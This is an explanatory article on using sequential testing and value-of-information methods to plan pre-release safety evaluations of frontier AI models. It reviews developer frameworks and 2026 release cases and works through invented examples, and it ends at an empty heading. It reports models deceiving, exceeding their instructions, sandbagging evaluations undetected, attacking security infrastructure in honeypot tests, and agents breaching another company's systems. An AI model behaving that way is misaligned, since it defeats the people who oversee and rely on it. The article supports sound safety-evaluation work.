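# Sequential testing and value-of-information planning for safety evaluations and fixes before a frontier AI model is released

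## What has to be decided before a frontier model is released?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best earlier models. Before release, its developer tests it for dangerous abilities and behaviour, fixes some of the faults found, and decides who may use it. Every test and fix takes money and time, and no amount of testing removes all doubt. Sequential testing and value-of-information planning help developers use that money and time well. A planner using these methods chooses each test based on how its result could affect the final decision, uses the results so far to choose the next step, and stops when more testing is no longer worth the money and time. Systems engineers developed much of the theory for engineered products. No frontier developer appears to have published a release plan built this way, so applying the theory to AI models still rests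 largely on inference.

### Release, restrict or withhold

A developer can end its testing by releasing the model, restricting it to certain users or uses, or withholding it. All three happened within one month in autumn 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't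 Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Two days later Google kept its Gemini 4 Argon from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) described a phased rollout that began with trusted security specialists in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. The restriction was brief, and on 13 October Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Anthropic restricts access on a standing basis. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

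A developer can still use a model that it withholds from customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. Some of the danger therefore remains whether or not the developer releases the model. As OpenAI noted in *Path to Astra* (2026), a model that takes unauthorised actions can cause harm during internal development as well as after release.

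### Evaluations and fixes

An evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside body runs on a model to learn about its abilities, behaviour or safeguards. In a small one, the tester might ask the model fifty questions about flaws in network software and count the right answers. Systems engineers call their equivalent a verification activity.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests large companies' models, describes four of the main kinds of evaluation. In automated question sets, the model answers many questions and software grades the answers, often against a rubric that experts wrote. In agent tasks, the model has tools and works through many steps by itself, for instance to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model, either following a set scenario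 or working towards a broad goal such as making a lot of money. Trials with human participants compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search.

Two other kinds of evaluation concern a model's restraint more than its ability. Safeguard tests measure how well refusals, filters and monitors hold up against people who try to get round them. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber "jailbreaks" (attempts to get a model past its restrictions), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Alignment audits check whether a model behaves in ways the developer does not want, such as deceiving or breaking rules, when it has the opportunity. OpenAI built one such test, a "honeypot", from very hard hacking exercises to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. Without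 the cyber safeguards that apply in normal use, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

Stronger evidence usually takes longer to gather. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry account, says automated benchmarks are quick but give an incomplete picture, while red-teaming and human trials take longer but come closer to real conditions. AISI says automated testing takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, while full red-teaming or human trials take up to several weeks. Even then, red-teamers usually try each scenario only once. Developers still combine many kinds of evidence for a single release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity and manipulation, as well as safeguard tests, an alignment assessment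 and outside testing.

A fix, which engineers call a correction activity, is a change meant to remove a fault. If the model helps with one type of cyberattack, the developer might retrain it to refuse, restrict who can use it, or add a classifier (a program that screens exchanges and blocks the dangerous ones). In *A UCB-based Tree Search Approach to Joint Verification-Correction Strategy*, Xu, Deng and Salado (2022) distinguish between rework (substituting a faulty part), repair (modifying the product) and redesign (modifying the product's design). A language model has no obvious part to swap out, so its developer has to train the model further or change the system around it.

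Fixes have side effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company chose a wide safety margin because of the model's cyber abilities, and that its classifiers would therefore keep blocking some harmless requests. OpenAI warned of similar side effects with Astra, including for defensive security work.

### What one result can teach

Suppose a developer judges, from earlier models and expert opinion, that out of 1,000 models like its new one, 800 would be acceptably safe and 200 would not. The prior, meaning the probability it gives to a claim before seeing a result, is then 80% for the claim that this model is acceptably safe. The developer has an evaluation that would flag 160 of the 200 unsafe models. That is a sensitivity of 80%: the probability that the evaluation flags a model that is in fact unsafe. It would also flag 80 of the 800 safe ones, a false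 alarm rate of 10%. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| | Unsafe | Acceptably safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

If the evaluation does not flag the model, the developer can disregard the first row. Of the remaining 760 models, 720 are safe, so the probability that the model is safe rises from 80% to about 95%. If the evaluation flags the model, the probability falls to 33%, because only 80 of the 240 flagged models are safe. These revised probabilities are called posteriors, and calculating them from the counts in this way applies Bayes' rule.

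The release threshold is the probability of being acceptably safe that a model must reach before the developer may release it. If the threshold is 90%, an unflagged model passes, with a probability of 95%, and a flagged one fails. If the threshold is 98%, this evaluation alone can't justify release, even when it doesn't flag the model.

Companies tend to state their thresholds in words. Ray quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", and the company judged that the safeguards on the earlier Astra "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A planner would need to express that uncertainty as a number.

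The error rates are just as hard to estimate. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they do not show that it does so unprompted. But a capability test becomes less sensitive if the model deliberately underperforms, and the developer may not know by how much.

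### Two costs of being wrong, or of finding out

An evaluation costs money to run, and it can also have a test-failure cost, which the developer incurs if the result is bad. If a flag in the example means a six-week delay at $5 million a week, the test-failure cost is $30 million. The developer bears this cost for the 80 safe models flagged in the table as well as the 160 unsafe ones. Because 240 of the 1,000 cases are flagged, the expected test-failure cost before the result is known is $7.2 million.

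Anthropic accepted such a delay in November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company had postponed a model's release and limited employees' use of it, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. In the essay announcing the delay, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote of "costly delays" and gave the example of pausing releases because the company's misuse classifiers did not meet the standard it wanted for more capable models.

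An evaluation that goes badly can also do direct damage. During a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym, AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to harden its infrastructure.

Harm cost is the loss if the developer releases an unsafe model, which is $1 billion in the example. After a clean result, 40 of the 760 remaining models are still unsafe, so release carries an expected loss of about $53 million. More testing would reduce that figure, but whether it is worth doing depends on its cost and how much it could reveal. Much of the harm may fall on people outside the company, who have no say in how it makes this calculation.

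### Where a fixed checklist goes wrong

The simplest way to organise these decisions is a checklist, where the developer runs the same evaluations on every model and releases each model that passes. A checklist is easy for outsiders to follow and makes models comparable, but it can waste a lot of effort.

Suppose the developer in the example adds a second, weaker evaluation, which flags 30% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones, with errors unrelated to those of the first. If the first evaluation is clean, the probability that the model is safe is 95% after a clean second result and 92% after a flag. If the first evaluation raises a flag, the probability is 36% or 25%. With a release threshold of 90%, the second result never changes the decision. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a result instead of before, not counting the cost of the result. It is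 zero for the second evaluation, but a developer with both evaluations on its checklist would pay for the second on every model.

That verdict applies only to this release decision. Frontier Model Forum notes that developers sometimes run extra evaluations to check and calibrate their understanding of a threat, and a result that is useless for this release may be useful for the next. A weak test can also change a release decision. If the threshold in the example were 93%, a flag from the second evaluation would put an otherwise acceptable model below it.

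The checklist's other shortcoming is that it doesn't show when a more expensive fix could save a test after a bad result. Of the 240 flagged models, 160 are unsafe. Retraining that cured three in four of the unsafe models and spoiled none of the safe ones would leave 200 of the 240 safe, or 83%. This is still too low, so the developer would have to test again. If the first evaluation works as well on the retrained model, a clean second run would raise the figure to 96%. A stronger, more expensive fix that cured nine in ten would reach 93% without a second run, and the developer might skip the retest if it trusted that cure rate.

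Real results are also seldom a single pass or fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in longer conversations the model did better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. A developer with mixed results has to weigh them against each other and decide which are worth fixing before release.

AISI has already moved some way from a fixed list of tests. In its pilot approach, it runs quick automated tests first, then slower and more intensive ones if the early findings are worrying or surprising. This saves time, but if a quick test misses a danger, AISI may never run the more intensive test that could have caught it. AISI treats how far quick tests can replace more intensive ones as an open scientific question.

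### The planning problem and its origins

The full problem starts with a trained model, a list of possible evaluations, a list of possible fixes and a limited amount of time. The planner must find the joint plan with the highest net expected value. A joint plan is a decision tree that gives the next test or fix after every possible result, until each branch ends in release, restriction or withholding. In the example, one branch runs from a flag through retraining and a clean retest to release. Another might run from a second flag to restricted access, because no time remains for another fix.

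The ideas behind this come from decision analysis, sequential analysis and systems engineering. Decision analysts, including Ronald Howard in the 1960s, worked out how much a piece of information is worth to someone making a choice. Abraham Wald and colleagues at Columbia University developed sequential analysis during the Second World War for industrial quality control, and Alan Turing independently arrived at a similar method while breaking German codes. Its basic tool is the sequential test, in which the decision to keep sampling depends on the results so far, so testing can stop early in clear cases. Systems engineering supplied the setting of a complex product with many parts, tests and possible repairs.

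In that field, Xu and colleagues treat verification as a series of decisions that aim for high confidence that the product meets its requirements, low risk of undetected problems, and little effort. These aims conflict because gaining confidence takes effort. The researchers point out that earlier planning methods chose only the tests and either assumed corrections were automatic or left them out. Engineers work out what each result implies from a system model, which describes the product's parts, their faults, and how test results depend on them. The model is often a Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain quantities with a probability table for each. *A Parallel Tempering Approach for Efficient Exploration of the Verification Tradespace* (2021) describes how engineers draw the network, fill in the priors from expert knowledge, and update the probabilities as results arrive, much as the developer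 above did with a single table of 1,000 models.

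## How do developers choose and time their evaluations now?

The current versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describe how each company tests its models for dangerous abilities and responds to the results. Each company sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. OpenAI's current version is the oldest of the three, from April 2025, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

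### What sets off an evaluation

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. It also tests agentic systems that substantially extend the frontier, even if only its own staff will use them, and existing models whose conditions of use change in an important way, such as when customers can now train them further. It first runs all of these through "scalable evaluations", automated tests that approximate a dangerous ability. OpenAI decides beforehand which score on each test would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold.

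Slower "deep dives" can follow, such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside assessments. OpenAI adopted this split because it now releases models more often and needs tests it can repeat quickly. It also uses deep dives to check that the automated tests still measure the right thing.

Google DeepMind does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, although it may skip this for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it runs a lighter check after a round of post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training). It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk.

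Because abilities can grow between full assessments, Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. If scores on a cyber test rose by five points a month and the company ran a full assessment every four months, the alert threshold would have to be at least 20 points below the critical level. Otherwise a model could pass one assessment without an alert and cross the critical level before the next. If progress doubled, the company would have to lower the alert threshold by another 20 points or test every two months. These figures are invented, and the framework contains no such calculation, but Google DeepMind does say it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress makes its safety buffer too small.

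An early version of Anthropic's policy included a similar margin, a sixfold buffer for the scaling-up of models. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. The company relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

Before 2026, Anthropic evaluated models in two stages. A preliminary assessment showed whether a model differed enough from earlier ones to need a comprehensive assessment. The company also tested at fixed intervals, at first every three months. In October 2024, after finishing one round three days late, it extended the interval to six months. It said that the extra days had improved the evaluations and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work.

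Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to release. The report covers all its publicly available models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days after recognising this to publish the analysis, so staff may already be using the model by then.

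Few companies set a fixed schedule for their evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was how clearly a company specified the frequency of its evaluations. Anthropic scored 100% because it had set both a time interval and an amount of additional computing that would trigger new tests. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

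These scores describe written commitments, and a company may test more or less often than it promises. Anthropic's score is for its policy before the 2026 rewrite. Version 3.4 keeps a schedule for reports, but the analyses in between depend on whether Anthropic itself judges a model to be "significantly more capable" or significantly riskier.

### What follows a bad result, and who decides

At OpenAI, the automated results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from different departments. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. It also weighs other evidence, including how reliable the test is, so a score above the preset level does not by itself mean that the model has crossed the threshold.

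OpenAI has two thresholds for each type of risk. A "High" model significantly increases an existing danger, and the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development. Once the safeguards are ready, the advisory group assesses how well they work. It can recommend releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, strengthening them, or limiting the release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

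When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind examines how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response, which usually means adding safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable, the company may change the alert threshold instead. This makes sense if the old threshold was too cautious, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the change was justified or merely convenient for the company. For a model at a critical level, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework leaves the decision to an unspecified "appropriate governance function".

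Anthropic lists the protections it plans at each threshold and, separately, the stronger measures it would like the whole industry to adopt. It does not promise to adopt the stronger measures if other developers don't, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections. Instead, it must explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision. If their case rests heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision.

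The companies do state some numbers. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automated research plausibly accounts for much of it. But Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both the severity and the probability of a harm. The companies also didn't set measurable standards for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

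Without a stated probability, two companies could use the same definition of severe harm and accept very different expected losses. For a harm of $500 billion, which would count as severe under OpenAI's definition, a company that accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance would be accepting an expected loss of $50 million, while one that accepted a 1 in 100 chance would be accepting $5 billion.

Anthropic has partly closed this gap. It says its Risk Reports "quantify risk" across its deployed models, and the reports must assess the risk that remains after safeguards. But its policy does not require that assessment to be a probability. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

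### How OpenAI handled Astra

The first case at the Critical level of OpenAI's framework came in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after expert assessments and a few days of striking results in internal evaluations. It gave no probability and was still testing.

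Before it had a firmer answer, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, stepped up testing of its safeguards, and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model for risky actions. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference computing it covered (the computing a model uses when it runs). Many training and evaluation jobs still had to be moved to more secure systems.

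OpenAI paused training for two weeks in response to both the Astra results and the Hugging Face break-in, so the whole delay cannot be attributed to one bad evaluation result.

Meanwhile, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

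On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. The evaluations continued after release, and on 22 September OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests to Astra's system card.

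OpenAI did not follow its written plan exactly. Under the 2025 framework, it was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. By 18 August, it had stopped some of its work on Astra and was continuing the rest under new controls, which it was still putting in place. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but on that date it still described a revision as future work.

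### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

A developer that follows a "cannot rule out" rule adds safeguards unless it has good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, even if it hasn't shown that the ability is present or likely. OpenAI applies the same logic to its monitoring alerts on a much smaller scale. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

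The rule looks as if it needs no estimate of risk, but it hides one. Suppose a developer judges that 200 out of 1,000 models like its new one would have a critical cyber ability. Its evaluation would flag 180 of those 200, and 80 of the other 800. If it does not flag the new model, 740 possibilities remain, and in 20 of them the model has the ability. The probability is therefore 2.7%. A developer that treats anything below 5% as ruled out would stop there, while one that uses 1% would add safeguards. (These figures are also invented.)

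A developer's probability cut-off for adding safeguards implies a ratio between the cost of the safeguards and the cost of the harm they would prevent. If the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent a harm costing $1 billion, they are worth adding whenever the probability of that harm is above 2%. A developer that adds them at 1% is acting as if the harm would cost at least $2 billion. OpenAI has published neither a cut-off nor the costs behind one, so outsiders can't tell how cautious its rule is.

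Developers still have a good reason to use the rule, because capability tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. A high score usually shows that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single attempt as a lower bound on the model's ability. If a model might be deliberately underperforming, the company plans either to work around this or to assume a cautious upper limit. When a test's sensitivity is this uncertain, a developer may reasonably prefer a rough, cautious rule to a precise posterior that it can't trust.

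The rule becomes less useful as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research at the time. But it found this harder to rule out with confidence than before, and had to rely on judgements "more subjective than we would like". The company had already decided to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This was sensible, because a test that can almost never rule out a danger will seldom change whether the developer takes precautions, so the developer may do better to take them from the start.

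A "cannot rule out" finding also leaves the release decision open. Because of this finding, OpenAI had to strengthen Astra's safeguards, but it needed separate tests and a separate judgement to decide when the safeguards were strong enough.

### How long outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators can find problems that a developer has missed, but only if they have enough time with the model. None of the three companies promises them a minimum testing period before release. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it decides a release needs deeper testing and if suitable testing is available and feasible. Google DeepMind says it may involve outside bodies "where appropriate", and in practice it has done so widely. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation risks.

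Anthropic does specify a period, but for reviewing a report rather than testing a model. It asks outside reviewers to comment publicly on a Risk Report within 30 days of receiving it. Reviewers see a nearly unredacted version and can challenge the company's reasoning and its redactions. The review is compulsory only if the company's oversight trust requests it, or if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold.

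In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Stelling and colleagues found that company policies offered little protection against this. No company scored above 25% for giving outsiders a say in how it designs its capability tests. Anthropic scored highest for letting outsiders repeat its tests, at 50%, but their involvement was still at the company's discretion.

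The Astra dates show how tight the schedule can be. When OpenAI announced its concerns on 7 August, it said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. A tester who received access that day would have had 27 days before release. By the UK AI Security Institute's estimates, this is enough for automated tests and perhaps one full round of red-teaming. It leaves little time for OpenAI to fix what the testers find and for the testers to test again. Outside testers might also have needed part of the 27 days to set up the extra security controls that OpenAI recommended for higher-risk evaluations.

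### What a planner would still need

The companies already follow much of the structure of a joint plan. They run quick tests before slow ones, respond to bad results with fixes or closer examination, and test safeguards before release. They can also release a model with limited access. Google DeepMind also bases the timing of its tests on the speed of progress.

The frameworks omit most of the numbers this planning needs, including priors and error rates for individual evaluations. OpenAI says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall", but its framework gives neither figure for any of its tests. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged models that have the problem. In the cyber example above, the evaluation flagged 180 of the 200 models with the ability, so recall was 90%. It flagged 260 models in total, so precision was 69%.

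The frameworks also do not quantify the burden of running an evaluation or of the delay it causes, although OpenAI's advisory group tries to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The frameworks set no numerical release threshold and no rule for when to stop testing. If the advisory group has time for only one of two deep dives, its members must judge for themselves which is more likely to change the decision and whether the answer is worth the wait.

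## How much is an evaluation worth before it is run?

OpenAI's advisory group could choose between two deep dives by working out what each is worth before seeing any results. To do this, a planner compares the best decision the developer could make now with the best decision it could make after each possible result. The comparison requires a prior, the evaluation's error rates, and a payoff for each decision if the model is safe and if it is unsafe.

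### Perfect and imperfect information

Much of this theory dates from the 1960s. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 2000), first published in 1961, applied the theory of utility and subjective probability to the economics of sampling. Ronald Howard's paper "Information Value Theory" followed in 1966.

Suppose a decision maker has to choose an action, *a*, without knowing the true state of the world, *s*. In a release decision, the actions might be to release or to withhold, and the states are that the model is safe or unsafe. P(s) is the probability of a state, and U(a, s) is the payoff of an action in that state. Someone who has to choose now should take the action with the highest average payoff, so the value of deciding now is

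V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

where Σ adds up over the states and max picks the best action. Perfect information would reveal the true state before the choice, and the decision maker could then pick the best action for each state separately:

Value of perfect information = Σₛ P(s) maxₐ U(a, s) − V₀

No evaluation can be worth more than this. A real evaluation gives a result, *r*, that shifts the probabilities without settling the matter. The decision maker then picks the best action for each result:

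Value of imperfect information = Σᵣ P(r) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | r) U(a, s) − V₀

Here P(s | r) is the posterior after result *r*. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) uses the same expression without subtracting V₀, which doesn't change which evaluation is best. Subtracting V₀ gives a fair price for the evaluation if the developer is risk-neutral, caring only about the average payoff.

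### The value of a first evaluation

Suppose that releasing a safe model is worth $100 million, releasing an unsafe one costs $1,000 million, and withholding the model is worth nothing. The prior probability that the model is safe is 85%. (These figures, like the others in this section's examples, are invented.) Releasing the model now would have an average payoff, in millions of dollars, of 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 1,000 = −65. The developer should therefore withhold it, so V₀ is zero. These payoffs imply a release threshold of 1,000/1,100, or 90.9%, the probability of safety at which release breaks even.

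With perfect information, the developer would release the model in the 85% of cases where it is safe and withhold it in the rest. Perfect information is therefore worth $85 million.

Now suppose the developer has an evaluation with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The probability that the model is safe and passes is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, and the probability that it is unsafe and passes is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. Releasing the model after a pass adds 0.765 × 100 − 0.03 × 1,000 = 46.5 million dollars to the expected value. After a flag, the probability that the model is safe falls to 41%, so the developer withholds it and gets nothing. The evaluation is therefore worth $46.5 million, a little over half the value of perfect information.

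This leaves out what the evaluation costs. If it costs $10 million to run, $36.5 million of value remains before subtracting the test-failure cost, which the developer would incur in the 20.5% of cases where the model is flagged. The evaluation is worth running as long as the test-failure cost is below about $178 million.

The value also depends heavily on the prior. The evaluation would be worth nothing if the prior were below 69%, because the developer would not release the model even after a pass, or above 98.8%, because the developer would release it even after a flag. The evaluation is worth most, $63.6 million, when the prior is exactly at the release threshold. A developer with the wrong prior may misjudge what its tests are worth as well as whether to release the model.

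### Can free information do harm?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that making a free observation before deciding never lowers expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's proof and traces the idea to earlier work, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

The example above shows how the proof works. The average payoff of −65 from releasing the untested model is the sum of 46.5 from the cases where the evaluation would have passed it and −111.5 from the cases where it would have flagged it. A developer that decides without the result gets both parts or neither, so the best it can do is not release, for a payoff of zero. If it sees the result first, it can release only if the model passes, for an average payoff of 46.5. In general, choosing the best action for each result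 never gives a lower total than choosing one action for all of them. The totals are equal if the same action is best whatever the result.

Good applied the same reasoning to evidence that people already have, since looking at one's own records is also an observation. A developer with old test results should use them, as long as looking them up takes almost no effort.

The proof assumes that the decision maker updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. It also assumes that the information doesn't change what each action is worth in a given state. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a post on Schwarz's philosophy blog, argues that free information can do harm even under these assumptions. In one of its cases, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography but would prefer the biography after learning who the villain is, so the reader does better to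 ignore a free plot summary. One commenter replied that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one.

Another of his cases is harder to redescribe. A reliable predictor has put $2 in a white box if she predicted that you would not look out of the window, and $1 in a black box if she predicted that you would. You think each prediction equally likely, and you may take one box. Without looking, you would take the white box, with an average payoff of $1. If you looked, you would conclude that she had predicted you would, so you would take the black box, whose average payoff is only 50 cents by your original probabilities. According to causal decision theory, which judges actions by what they cause, you should not look.

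Most evaluations are unlike this, but they can break Good's assumptions in more ordinary ways. Suppose the model in the example deliberately underperforms, so that the evaluation's sensitivity is 30% while the developer still believes it is 80%. The developer would release the model after a pass and lose $28.5 million on average. It would do better to withhold the model without testing it, even if the test were free.

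### A second evaluation, and a third

After one pass, the probability that the model is safe is 96.2%, and releasing it has an average payoff of $58.5 million. Suppose the developer has a second evaluation with the same error rates as the first and independent errors. It would flag the model 12.6% of the time, and a flag would lower the probability of safety to 76%, below the threshold. Withholding the model in those cases would avoid an expected loss of $30.2 million from unsafe models and give up an expected $9.6 million from safe ones, so the second evaluation is worth $20.6 million.

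After two passes, a third evaluation is worth nothing. The probability that the model is safe is already 99.1%, and a flag would only reduce it to 93.5%, so the developer would release the model whatever the result. A second evaluation that always repeats the first result is also worth nothing, however accurate it is. Two sets of questions drawn from the same source may almost always give the same result.

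The value of one more evaluation can rise or fall as results come in:

| Results so far | Probability safe | Best decision now | Value of one more evaluation ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | Withhold | 46.5 |
| One pass | 96.2% | Release | 20.6 |
| One flag | 41.5% | Withhold | 0 |
| Two passes | 99.1% | Release | 0 |
| One pass and one flag | 76.1% | Withhold | 20.7 |
| Two flags | 8.1% | Withhold | 0 |

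Each value in the table is for a developer that will run no more evaluations after the next one. The order of the results does not affect the probability that the model is safe, but the developer must count all of them. If it ignored a flag and counted only the pass from a new evaluation, it would believe that the model was 96% likely to be safe when the evidence supported only 76%.

If the developer has three such evaluations, and they are free, its best plan is to run two and use the third only if they disagree. It then releases the model if it has two passes. This plan is worth $67 million and uses 2.2 evaluations on average. (Similar reasoning applies to stopping partway through a single evaluation, where each answer is a small result of its own.)

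### Which evaluation should come first?

If a model must pass every evaluation on a list and the developer stops at the first failure, the order of the evaluations affects the cost but not the decision. When the results are independent, the average cost is lowest if the developer runs the evaluations in increasing order of cost divided by probability of failure.

For example, evaluation A costs $1 million and the model has a 5% chance of failing it, while evaluation B costs $10 million and the model has a 40% chance of failing it. If A goes first, the developer pays $1 million, plus $10 million in the 95% of cases where the model passes, for an average of $10.5 million. If B goes first, the average is $10 million + 0.6 × $1 million = $10.6 million. The ratio of cost (in millions of dollars) to the chance of failure is 20 for A and 25 for B, so the rule also puts A first, even though B is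 much more likely to end the testing. If the chance of failing A were only 3%, its ratio would be about 33 and B should go first.

The rule follows from comparing the two orders. If *c* is the cost of an evaluation and *q* its probability of failure, then

A first costs c(A) + (1 − q(A)) × c(B)

B first costs c(B) + (1 − q(B)) × c(A)

Running A first costs less if q(B) × c(A) is less than q(A) × c(B), or equivalently if c(A)/q(A) is less than c(B)/q(B). In a longer list, swapping two neighbouring evaluations doesn't change the cost of the others, because the developer reaches the later ones only if the model passes both. The developer can therefore save money by swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order.

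A quick test that costs a tenth as much as a slow one should go first if it is at least a tenth as likely to find a failure. AISI's practice of running quick tests before slow ones fits this rule if the quick tests find failures often enough for their cost.

The rule requires that passing one evaluation not change the chance of a flag on the next, which is a stronger kind of independence than the earlier example had. In that example, the chance of a flag fell from 20.5% before any testing to 12.6% after a pass, because a pass made it more likely that the model was safe. The rule therefore suits evaluations of unrelated faults better than repeated tests for the same fault. It also assumes that testing stops at the first failure. A developer that intends to fix the fault and carry on may need the other results anyway.

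A planner must also decide how early to test. Boutilier's *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* considers a traveller whose route may be blocked further on. The value of checking the road at a given point is the probability that it is blocked, multiplied by what the traveller saves by finding out there instead of at the blockage.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a traveller's road is already blocked. If it is, the traveller will lose 60 minutes by driving up to the blockage, 30 by turning off at the last junction, or 25 by taking another route from the start. Checking at the last junction therefore saves an average of 0.2 × (60 − 30) = 6 minutes, and checking at the start saves 0.2 × (60 − 25) = 7. But if the traveller is going to check at the junction anyway, the early check saves only one more minute. Similarly, a developer that will test the finished model thoroughly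 should value a test during training only for what it gains by knowing sooner.

### Evaluations that pay off only together

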